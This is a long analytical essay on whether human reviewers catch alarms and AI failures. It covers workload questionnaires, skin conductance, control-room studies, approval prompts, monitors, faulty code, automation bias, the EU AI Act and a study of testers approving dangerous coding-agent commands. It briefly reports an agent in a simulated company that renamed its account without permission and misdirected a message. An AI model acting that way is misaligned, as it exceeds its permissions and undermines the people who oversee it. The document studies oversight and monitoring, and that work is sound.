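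Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) say in *Synthetic TLX* that most researchers now use the raw version, because the weighting takes time and its benefit is unclear. Some also drop a scale. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020) left out physical demand in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* because their participants only had to watch medical monitors. Without that scale, the operator's raw score would be 68. So the same answers can produce quite different scores. Kuo and colleagues also note that there is no universal threshold at which workload exceeds a person's capacity. A supervisor therefore can't rely on a fixed score, such as 70, to decide when to step in.

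The timing of the questionnaire is a bigger problem. Suppose the operator fills it in after learning that the reactor has overheated. She might rate her performance 90 instead of 40 and her frustration 90 instead of 60. Her raw score would rise from 58.3 to 71.7, although the task was no harder. People who failed may therefore score high partly because they know they failed.

Kuo and colleagues tried to estimate workload before anyone does the task. They had AI agents predict the NASA-TLX ratings that people would give, and compared the predictions with ratings from 162 people who drafted emails, used a shopping website or talked to an AI agent. The predictions were closest when the agent took on a human persona and carried out the task, though agents and people were sensitive to different sources of workload. Such predictions would come early enough to be useful, but researchers would still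 have to show that they forecast people's mistakes as well as how hard people will say a task was.

### What skin conductance responds to

Skin conductance rises with sweating. A sensor measures it in microsiemens between two electrodes, often on the fingers. *Wearable Technologies for Mental Workload, Stress, and Emotional State Assessment* divides the signal into two components. The slow one, the skin conductance level, mostly follows a person's general arousal. The fast one consists of brief skin conductance responses, usually to particular events.

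An operator's skin conductance might rise from 4 to 6 microsiemens over a difficult 15 minutes, with a small peak after each alarm. A peak suggests that her body reacted to the alarm, but it comes too late to forecast whether she will notice the alarm. A forecast would have to use her skin conductance before the alarm or the number of peaks in the preceding minutes.

Neither component is specific to stress. Lachowicz and colleagues list emotion, novelty, uncertainty, body temperature, movement and differences between people's nervous systems among the other influences. The operator's level might rise because the control room is warm or because she has just walked to another screen. The researchers tested everyone in the same room between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m., but they did not measure the temperature of the room or of people's hands.

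Drift over a session can also look like an effect of stress. The wearables study compared a wristband with a laboratory sensor on the same tasks, and the two agreed fairly well. But the stressful version of each task always came last, so any steady rise in the readings during the session would have made that version look more arousing. The study also measured stress with the time pressure and frustration scales of NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. Researchers can hardly use such ratings to show that stress and workload differ.

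Skin conductance may be better at detecting habituation to repeated alarms. *Measuring Habituation to Auditory Warnings Using Behavioral and Physiological Data* (2024) had people operate simulated construction equipment and press the brake whenever they heard a warning. They reacted more slowly as the warnings repeated. The slowly changing level of skin conductance tracked this slowing better than the study's other measures of skin conductance and brain activity.

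The result is promising, but the experiment measured slower reactions rather than missed warnings. Any measure that drifts steadily through a session will tend to correlate with reactions that slow steadily during it. A better test would change the warning sound halfway through. If the skin conductance level follows habituation, it should shift when people start reacting quickly again, rather than keep drifting as before.

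Both low and high skin conductance could also be warning signs. The construction study treated skin conductance as a sign of alertness, which implies that a low level is a concern, but a supervisor looking for stress would worry about a high level. A detector meant to catch both would have to warn at either extreme, and someone would have to determine the safe range for each operator.

### When the measures disagree

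Lachowicz and colleagues tested whether NASA-TLX ratings rise with skin conductance. Fifty adults, about 20 years old on average, spent eight minutes pressing buttons in response to a rapid series of colours and sounds. Their average skin conductance more than doubled, from 4.0 microsiemens at rest to 8.6 during the task. But the size of a person's increase was not significantly correlated with their NASA-TLX rating. Spearman's rho, which compares people's ranks on the two measures, was 0.126 (p = 0.383).

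A correlation that weak could easily be chance, but the study was too small to show that the two measures are unrelated. It could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.39 or more. Its result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a close relationship is very unlikely but a modest one is possible. The effort scale alone came closer to statistical significance, with a correlation of 0.26 and a p-value of 0.068.

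The task may also have obscured some agreement between the two measures. The computer sped up or slowed down to suit each person, which probably made the task about equally demanding for everyone. With less variation in demand, any agreement would be harder to detect. The analysis also compared people with one another, using a single reading for each. One operator may sweat more than another regardless of workload, so comparing their readings would reveal little about who is busier, even if each person's readings rise and fall with her own workload. A supervisor who wanted to use the sensor would need to know whether they do, which can't be determined from one reading per person.

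Other measures of workload also give different results, though sometimes they differ only in how much change they show. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* (Boehm, Matzke and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison in which Strayer and colleagues gave drivers extra tasks of varying difficulty. After other sources of variation were set aside, workload accounted for 95% of the variation in scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, 76% of the variation in responses to a simple signal, and 33% of the variation in a brain-wave measure. All three measures detected the difference in difficulty. The percentage may be highest for the questionnaire partly because the drivers knew which task they had just done and expected it to be hard.

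Differences in effort may explain some of the disagreement. An operator who tries harder may keep catching alarms while her skin conductance and workload rating both rise. Another may give up on the less important alarms, which could make his work feel easier and calm him down, so he would look like the safer operator on both measures. Boehm and colleagues mention a similar example from Wickens, where a rule of thumb feels easier than a careful calculation but is less accurate.

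### A difference, a correlation and a forecast

Researchers can mean three things when they say that a measure reveals workload or stress. Its average score may differ between easy and hard conditions. It may correlate with performance, so that people with higher scores make more mistakes. Or it may forecast whether a particular person will miss the next alarm. A supervisor would need that forecast to step in at the right moment, and a measure can do the first two things without providing it.

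An experiment with enough participants can firmly establish that stress raises average skin conductance, even if calm and stressed readings overlap too much for anyone to infer much about one person. Haucke and colleagues found that skin conductance rose by about 0.7 of a standard deviation when observers criticised people during a memory task. If calm and stressed readings formed two bell curves that far apart, someone who saw one reading and had to guess which curve it came from would be right at most 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

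Said and colleagues collected 1,160 questionnaires from 128 anaesthesia and intensive care staff, who had looked at patient monitors or blood-clotting results and then tried to identify what was wrong. The staff rated the task as harder when they had to do sums at the same time, and as easier when they gave the right answer. Said and colleagues call the relationship with correct answers "predictive validity", but the staff filled in the questionnaire after answering. Those who felt unsure of an answer may have rated the task as harder for that reason, and less confident staff did give higher ratings.

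Boehm and colleagues attempted a true forecast. In their study, 46 people looked after three, five or seven simulated drones, clicking on each one to refuel it when it ran low. Every three to five seconds, a buzzer on their shoulder vibrated for up to a second, and they had to press a pedal. People missed more buzzes and responded more slowly when they had more drones.

Boehm and colleagues then used the previous few seconds of play to forecast each response. They considered how low the fuel was, how often the person had checked it, and whether the person had missed the previous buzz. They built their models on data from some participants and tested them on others. This is a demanding test, but a commercial product would have to pass it with every new customer.

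Recent events helped to forecast how quickly people would respond to a buzz, but not whether they would respond. The best forecasts of misses used only the number of drones and how long the session had lasted. Adding the drones' fuel level to the model made its forecasts of misses worse for new people, even though people tended to miss more buzzes when their drones were low on fuel.

Other measures might still give better forecasts. Boehm and colleagues also recorded skin conductance, but did not analyse it in this study. A model fitted to one person might do better too. The participants knew that the drones took priority, so they may have ignored some buzzes on purpose, and there might be no sign of that decision in the three seconds before a buzz.

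Forecasts of whether a drone would crash in the next five seconds were more successful. But a drone crashes because it runs out of fuel, so a forecast that uses the fuel level partly reflects the state of the drone rather than the person. The same problem arises in the formaldehyde plant.

### Three faults and four kinds of support

Amazu and colleagues tried to predict failure from records that control rooms already keep, because operators may find sensors intrusive. Each of the 92 participants faced three faults, and the analysis used data from 87 of them. In the easiest scenario, the tank's automatic pressure control failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. The hardest scenario was the cooling fault with a flood of alarms.

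Participants worked with one of four kinds of support. One group had paper procedures and no alarm prioritisation. A second had paper procedures and prioritised alarms, and a third had on-screen procedures and prioritised alarms. The last had the same support as the third group, plus an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and suggested what to do. The table gives the success rates estimated by the researchers' main statistical model.

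| Support | Pressure control failure | Nitrogen supply failure | Cooling failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures only | 99% | 69% | 22% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 99% | 87% | 52% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 99% | 86% | 36% |
| The same, plus AI support | 98% | 91% | 31% |

In the cooling failure, people with prioritised alarms and paper procedures succeeded more than twice as often as those without prioritised alarms (p = 0.034). They also acknowledged and silenced more alarms and kept control for longer, although their settings were further from the written procedure. Both groups faced about the same number of alarms, so if prioritisation helped, it probably made the alarms easier to deal with rather than preventing them.

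The evidence for this is weaker than the jump from 22% to 52% suggests. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups of 22 and 23 people, so one or two would probably have reached significance by chance. The groups with on-screen procedures and AI support also had prioritised alarms, but they did much worse. Across all three groups with prioritised alarms, about 40% of people succeeded, compared with 22% in the remaining group. Chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in seven. On-screen procedures might have cancelled out the benefit of prioritisation, but the difference between screen and paper was not significant either.

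AI support made people much faster in the two easier scenarios but brought no clear improvement in the hardest one. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that operators who rely too much on such a system may become less aware of what is happening in the plant. If they also feel less busy, a low workload rating could be falsely reassuring.

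### Testing the 89.5% accuracy figure

The model classified each run as a success or a failure. Amazu and colleagues repeatedly trained it on some of the runs and tested it on the rest, and it was right 89.5% of the time. The number of alarms was the most informative input, followed by the scenario. The number of alarms acknowledged, the number of displays opened and the response time mattered less. Reaction time, measured from the start of the fault until the operator switched the relevant control to manual, had no predictive value.

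The 89.5% accuracy should be judged against the 72% that someone would get by always forecasting success, since 59 of the 82 runs in a typical test were successes. The estimated success rates in the table suggest that forecasting failure for every cooling fault and success for everything else would be more accurate than always forecasting success.

| Forecasting rule | Failures caught, out of 23 | Successes wrongly forecast as failures, out of 59 | Accuracy |
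|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast success | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| Forecast failure only for the cooling fault | about 18 | about 10 | about 82% |
| The full model | about 18 | about 3 | 89.5% |

The simple rule uses no information about the operator but catches about as many failures as the full model. The full model raises fewer false alarms because it can identify some of the operators who cope with the cooling fault. That would be useful if the model could identify them in advance.

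The number of alarms probably can't forecast failure, at least not in this form, because it was partly a result of the operator's mistakes. Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that the count reflects what operators did, rightly or wrongly. They counted every alarm during the run, including repeats. In the cooling scenario, they also defined failure as setting off the reactor's highest temperature alarm. A failed run therefore included at least one alarm that a successful run could not, and probably several more as the temperature climbed.

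Response time has a similar flaw. For the cooling fault, it meant the time of the operator's last action before the temperature shot up, which nobody can know until the temperature has shot up. One description of the model's inputs also includes two measures of how well the run went, the plant's recovery time and the accuracy of the operator's settings, but another description leaves them out.

A fairer test would use only the first five minutes of each run to forecast what happened afterwards. It would also put all three of a person's runs in either the training data or the test data, so that the model was never tested on someone it had been trained on. Amazu and colleagues don't describe doing this, but Boehm and colleagues did test their models on new people. If the number of alarms in the first five minutes still gave better forecasts than the simple rule, it would be a real warning sign.

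Reaction time is one of the few inputs that could be available early enough for a forecast, since many operators switched to manual well before the end. It is also the closest of these measures to the response times in alarm experiments. However, it did not predict anything, which suggests that a quick first response did not guarantee a correct one.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Amazu and colleagues also added people's ratings to a second, simpler model, and two of the ratings significantly predicted failure. People who reported more workload on the NASA-TLX failed more often. Those who reported more situation awareness on a questionnaire, meaning a better grasp of what is going on and what will happen next, failed less often.

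Adding the ratings did not make the forecasts more accurate. The simpler model was right 86% of the time without them and 84% with them. The model with ratings no longer included the number of alarms or the kind of support, so the ratings seem to have carried much of the same information.

The ratings also came too late to forecast a missed alarm in the same scenario, because participants filled in the surveys during a break after each one (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). Someone whose plant had just shut down would have had good reason to report high frustration, poor performance and a weak grasp of events. The ratings may reflect a state that contributed to the failure, or just the person's reaction to it.

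The experiment included a measure without this problem. The researchers interrupted most participants at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes to ask what was happening in the plant and what would happen next. When Amazu and colleagues used an automated method to select the best predictors, the selection included both questionnaires filled in after the run but not the questions asked during it. This would be expected if the outcome had influenced the questionnaire answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the group with AI support answered the questions during the run at different times, which may have made their answers harder to compare.

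Participants also wore a watch that recorded skin conductance, but the models did not use those recordings, so the plant experiment does not show whether skin conductance can forecast missed alarms. The models forecast whether the whole run would succeed, not whether the operator would miss an alarm. An operator could overlook several minor alarms and still save the reactor.

### Why rare misses produce so many false forecasts

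Even a sensor that detected stress very well would forecast misses poorly if operators rarely missed alarms. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 alarms, 2,000 of them while she is stressed. She misses 3% of the alarms that come when she is stressed (60) and 1% of the others (80), for a total of 140 misses. A sensor correctly identifies 90% of her stressed moments and 90% of her calm ones, and it forecasts a miss whenever it detects stress.

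| | Sensor that is 90% accurate | Perfect stress sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a miss | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| Forecasts that come true | 62 | 60 |
| False forecasts | 2,538 | 1,940 |
| Misses without a forecast | 78 | 80 |

About 98% of the ordinary sensor's forecasts are false. With a perfect stress sensor, 97% would still be false, because the operator responds to 97 out of every 100 alarms even when she is stressed. Both sensors also fail to forecast more than half of the misses, because she is calm most of the time and sometimes misses alarms when calm. Better forecasts would need information about what causes particular misses, such as whether she is in the middle of a calculation when the alarm sounds.

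The same sensor's forecasts would come true far more often in a laboratory. Suppose the operator missed 29% of alarms when calm and 46% when stressed, the rates at which students in the air traffic control experiment missed tones with one aircraft and with two. Then 41% of the sensor's forecasts would come true instead of 2%. A company could therefore report much better results from a difficult simulation and sell a device whose forecasts were almost always wrong in an ordinary control room.

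How much the false forecasts matter depends on how the forecasts are used. If each one went to a supervisor as an alert, the supervisor would have good reason to start ignoring them. The computer could instead repeat the alarm whenever the sensor forecast a miss. If repeating an alarm always worked, this would prevent one miss for every 42 alarms repeated, or 62 misses in total. Repeating every alarm, with no sensor, would prevent only one miss for every 71 repeated, but 140 in total.

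## How an AI warning differs from an alarm

The last premise of the argument is that people miss AI warnings for the same reasons that operators miss alarms. Whether that is plausible depends on what a person has to do to handle each signal. An operator in the formaldehyde plant may have trouble noticing the methanol tank's alarm, but once she does, she can look up what to do in the written procedure. A programmer can hardly fail to notice an approval prompt, because the agent stops until someone answers it, but deciding how to answer is hard.

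### Four kinds of AI warning

Human review is still the usual safeguard for AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

An approval prompt comes before the agent acts. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web on a person's behalf, needs approval before it does anything irreversible (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). If a user asks it to buy museum tickets, it finds the museum's website, picks the tickets and stops before paying. The user sees the proposed payment, a log of the agent's steps and some screenshots. To answer well, the user has to check that the tickets are for the right day and that the museum is open then, which the payment page may not show. The user can approve or refuse, change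 the plan, or take over the browser. There is no deadline, but the purchase waits until the user answers.

A flagged item usually arrives after the event and waits in a queue. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans and separate software flags possible misdiagnoses. A senior radiologist might open a flagged case and see the scan, the AI's finding and the first doctor's report. She has to read the scan again to decide whether the report is right. She can correct the report, call the ward, or tell the safety officer that the AI seems to be getting less accurate. She decides how long to spend on each case, within the hours the hospital sets aside for reviews.

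The emergency doctor who first read that scan may have seen a low-confidence mark. The AI tool highlights a suspicious region and gives a probability of bleeding, say 55%. The screen doesn't require her to respond to the number, but she has to work out what it means. About 55 out of 100 such scans will show bleeding if the tool's probabilities are accurate for patients like this one, and she has to judge whether they are. Then she has to combine the probability with what she sees in the scan and what she knows about the patient. She can start treatment, order another test or ask a colleague, and she may have only minutes.

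*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding agents in everyday use, found that agents such as Claude Code stop to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns and rarely signal uncertainty. When such an agent expresses no doubt, that is little evidence that its work is sound.

A monitor's alert comes from a second system that watches the first. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Suppose a monitor had sent a supervisor an alert with a written explanation that the agent had renamed an account without permission. The supervisor would have to check the explanation against a log of 201 events and look for damage that the alert left out, such as the misdirected message.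 She could dismiss the alert, or stop the agent and restore the account's name. The agent would keep running while she read, unless the monitor had paused it.

### Comparing them with an alarm

The table gives the typical case for each kind of warning. A designer can change many of the entries, for instance by making a low-confidence mark block the screen until the doctor responds.

| | Classic alarm | Approval prompt | Flagged item | Low-confidence mark | Monitor's alert |
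|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it go unnoticed? | Yes | Hardly, but people can answer without reading it | Only if nobody opens it | Easily | Yes, unless it pauses the agent |
| What response does it need? | Often a set procedure | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement, perhaps after a set first step |
| What sets the pace? | The plant | The reviewer, while the agent waits | The reviewer, within a quota | The patient's condition | The agent |
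| Is there an agreed right answer? | Usually | Often | Often | Usually, but perhaps only later | Often |
| Does the person learn the outcome? | Usually, and soon | Often not | Sometimes | Sometimes | Mostly if they investigate |

The experiments on inattentional deafness used signals that people could fail to notice, so they are most relevant to low-confidence marks and to alerts that don't pause the agent. A small "55%" beside a scan could be as easy to overlook as the flashing message that most people missed at one point in the simulated take-off. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a programmer will see a prompt that blocks their work. The programmer might still overlook one dangerous word in a long command, but the experiment in which students listened for a high tone didn't test this, because they had nothing to read.

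In most alarm experiments, people also knew which button to press, so researchers could measure success by counting responses. That count would reveal little about approval prompts. The difference is a matter of degree, since the plant operators also needed judgement to handle the cooling failure. But judging an agent's work can require information that isn't in the warning. Wang and colleagues had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed agent runs. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and its visible symptom appeared after a median gap of 67% of the run. A person who sees only the latest step may therefore see a reasonable action based on an old mistake.

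The need for judgement also changes what "workload" means. The students in the air traffic control experiment missed tones because they were busy steering aircraft. For someone who reviews AI outputs all day, the warnings are the main task, and more warnings mainly mean less time for each. A programmer who does other work while an agent runs is more like the students. Eight of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to use an agent this way.

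Much of the alarm research depends on the machine setting the pace. The breast screening studies are a better guide for a reviewer who can leave an item in a queue, although a strict quota would bring back some of the time pressure. Postponing a review can also make it harder. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said it was hard to go back to the agent's work after not checking it immediately.

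Researchers can calculate sensitivity and criterion only if they can sort outputs into wrong and sound. Participants in the same study tried to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe website with the agent's help. Three of the ten attempts produced reasonable but incomplete answers, and in another the participant noticed an error but decided it was acceptable. It is unclear whether these count as misses. Participants' idea of a correct answer also changed as the agent worked. Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting obvious faults, but their results are then less informative about cases where competent reviewers would disagree.

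People learn whether to distrust an alarm by seeing how often it is right. Someone who reviews an AI's warnings may notice the false ones but not the true ones she dismisses. Suppose she carefully checks 100 warnings in her first week and finds that 95 are false. She then starts to dismiss most of them, and some of the faults she lets through don't cause visible trouble for months. To her, the checks wasted time and the dismissals did no harm. By contrast, an operator who ignores a true alarm about an overheating reactor often finds out within minutes. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be stronger for AI warnings than for alarms, even if both are equally reliable.

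### Faulty code that looked fine

If people miss warnings mostly because they don't notice them, those who look closely at an AI's work should catch most of its faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people who each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible fault, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment identifying the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault that the check did not detect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it didn't guarantee correct code.

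In one silent fault, a program that calculated a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 faults they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the prompts, tests and edits to see how far each person got.

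| How far the person got | Number of silent faults |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Investigated a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Only five of the 43 failures closely resemble a missed alarm, where a test result revealed the fault and the person didn't recognise it. In 34 cases, nobody had run a test that would reveal it. A louder signal would not have helped these people unless it also showed them where to look. The exact numbers depend on the researchers' judgement about what each person was trying to do, and two coders agreed on only 75% of a sample. Everyone could also read the faulty code throughout, so in a sense they all had the evidence.

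Lack of knowledge explains some of the failures. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Time pressure is a less likely explanation, because people decided for themselves when the code was good enough to hand over. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't show that spending longer would have helped, since fixing a fault takes time. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish the successes from the failures.

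Participants readily dealt with the visible faults, which suggests that a specific, written explanation can be very effective. But they couldn't finish a task until the check passed, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a monitor's alert they could dismiss. A monitor also can't explain a fault it hasn't found. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible, so monitors may also do worst on the faults that people find hardest.

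Seeing their results may have helped people fix many more silent faults. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed people how their solutions had done, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. People were about as likely as before to check beyond the required test, but they were more likely to recognise a fault. Practice could account for some of the improvement. One participant also said the results suggested there might be a trap in the questions, which few programmers at work have such good reason to expect.

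The visible faults seem to have made people more alert only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and overall, people did no better on silent faults after a visible fault than before one.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing classifier

An AI can also become less reliable without any warning. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero, when they also made the audio and visual cues conflict. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned without prompting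 that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

If the AI was wrong every time in the last step, the physicians overruled it at least 58% of the time, because each correct answer meant disagreeing with it. It is harder to say how many of their mistakes came from trusting it, because that depends on how often they would have misjudged the same sounds without it. The conflicting cues may also have made the sounds harder for anyone to classify.

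One group formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. This should help if people make mistakes because they see the AI's answer before thinking for themselves. It did not improve their performance, and in the last step they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. They may have had too little confidence in their first opinion to stick to it, or been too poor at identifying the sounds for the order to matter. Neely points out that 38% of the participants were still in training and that most real AI failures are less abrupt.

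### Automation bias and overload

Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Following the AI is not a bias in itself. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a heart sound is normal or abnormal and is right 70% of the time on her own. Assume also that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI's reliability is r and hers is s, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is:

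r(1 − s) ÷ [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s]

| AI's reliability | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | Follow the AI |
| 60% | 39% | Trust her own judgement |
| 50% | 30% | Trust her own judgement |
| 0% | 0% | Trust her own judgement |

At first, a physician should defer to the AI whenever they disagree. If she still does so after its reliability falls to 60%, she is giving it too much weight. To avoid this, she would need to know that the AI had become less reliable, but most of the physicians did not report noticing the change.

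Overload, by contrast, can cause mistakes whether or not an AI has given an answer. A reviewer with automation bias may be well rested and have plenty of time. An experiment could separate the two by varying both the workload and whether people see a wrong answer from the AI. The table uses made-up numbers to show the error rates one might expect.

| Cause of the extra mistakes | Light work, no AI answer | Light work, wrong AI answer | Heavy work, no AI answer | Heavy work, wrong AI answer |
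|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Automation bias at any workload | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Leaning on the AI only when busy | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

A study of only busy people given a wrong AI answer would find 40% in every case. The cause matters because a lighter workload would help in the first and third cases but not in the second. The third case is plausible because earlier research cited by Dissanayake and colleagues found that workload affects how much people rely on automation. But neither the coding experiment nor the heart-sound experiment varied the workload, so their results can't show which case is closest to the truth.

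A reviewer responding to a monitor's alert can show automation bias (too much trust in a machine) and the cry-wolf effect (often too little trust) at the same time. She may dismiss the alert because she trusts the agent and has stopped believing the monitor. If she trusts the monitor too much, she may instead approve whatever it doesn't flag.

Better explanations don't necessarily solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster with the new display, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. Those who missed an error with it were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable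 process. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a concern.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias but not overload. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also enable the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

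- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Organisations using high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

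These duties do not apply yet. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, signed in July 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. For AI in products that need independent safety assessment, they take effect on 2 August 2028. The heart-sound classifier would probably fall into the second group as a medical device, while an ordinary coding agent would probably not be covered. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

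Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal that clinicians need four things to oversee medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The Act's oversight duties explicitly cover all but time, though a court might decide that "necessary support" includes it.

Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. The programmers in the coding experiment knew the check was incomplete but still failed to fix most of the silent faults. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An earlier version by Laux (2025) proposes that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. There may still be time for that, since the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline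 shows that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was out by October 2026.

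## What reviewers of AI output have been measured to miss

Rules on human oversight assume that people who can stop an AI system will usually recognise when they should. The Claude Code testers could refuse any command, but they let 910 of 1,053 dangerous ones through. Anthropic also tested the same commands in auto mode, where a second AI model decides whether each one may run. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

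### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited the testers, whom Anthropic describes as paid developers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The experimenters changed only the text of the prompt, so approving the altered prompt did no damage.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

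| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, auto mode and the testers together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that the check flagged as doubtful, but the study didn't test that.

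Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. A gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. Even so, testers approved 85% of the commands that auto mode blocked.

A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% should be read alongside how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in employees' sessions. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, so real cases may be harder to spot than planted ones. Anthropic published the later study to justify making auto mode the default, and doesn't explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they came from categories that the check's rules already covered,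 the check had an advantage.

The testers' sensitivity and criterion remain uncertain because their false-alarm rate is missing. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind, their d′ would be about 0.8, not much better than Ruth's, and they would mostly need help telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused only one harmless prompt in 1,000, their d′ would be about 2.0, closer to Omar's, and they would mostly need a reason to be less trusting.

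### Why fatigue can't explain most of the misses

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This steep relative decline resembles the vigilance decrement.

But testers were already missing 83% of commands near the start. If they had kept catching 17% throughout, they would have caught 179 commands instead of 143, so the later decline accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. After 50 prompts, testers missed about 95 in 100 commands, but they would have missed 83 at the early rate. This calculation assumes that testers were not yet tired early in the session, which is plausible but depends on how Anthropic defined "early".

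The decline may not be due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who approve prompts without reading them may get through more prompts in a session. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands, while 40% are hasty and catch 5%. Together they catch 17%. If only the hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the catch rate falls to 5% by that point without anyone becoming less careful.

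Randomising the timing would not completely solve this, because a tester who finishes after 30 prompts can't receive a dangerous command at the 51st. The experimenters could assign each person an early or late position in advance and give everyone enough work to reach both. The later dangerous commands were probably not harder to recognise, since auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands throughout.

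Testers may also have learned from 50 safe prompts to expect the 51st to be safe. A break would help separate this from fatigue, since rest shouldn't undo what they learned. Anthropic reports no measure of stress or workload, so the study can't show whether the testers who missed the command were under more strain than those who caught it.

### Habit, expectation, low stakes and unclear commands

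Many developers were probably used to approving prompts before the study began. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about permission prompts. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. The sample is small, but this habit would explain why testers missed so many commands from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

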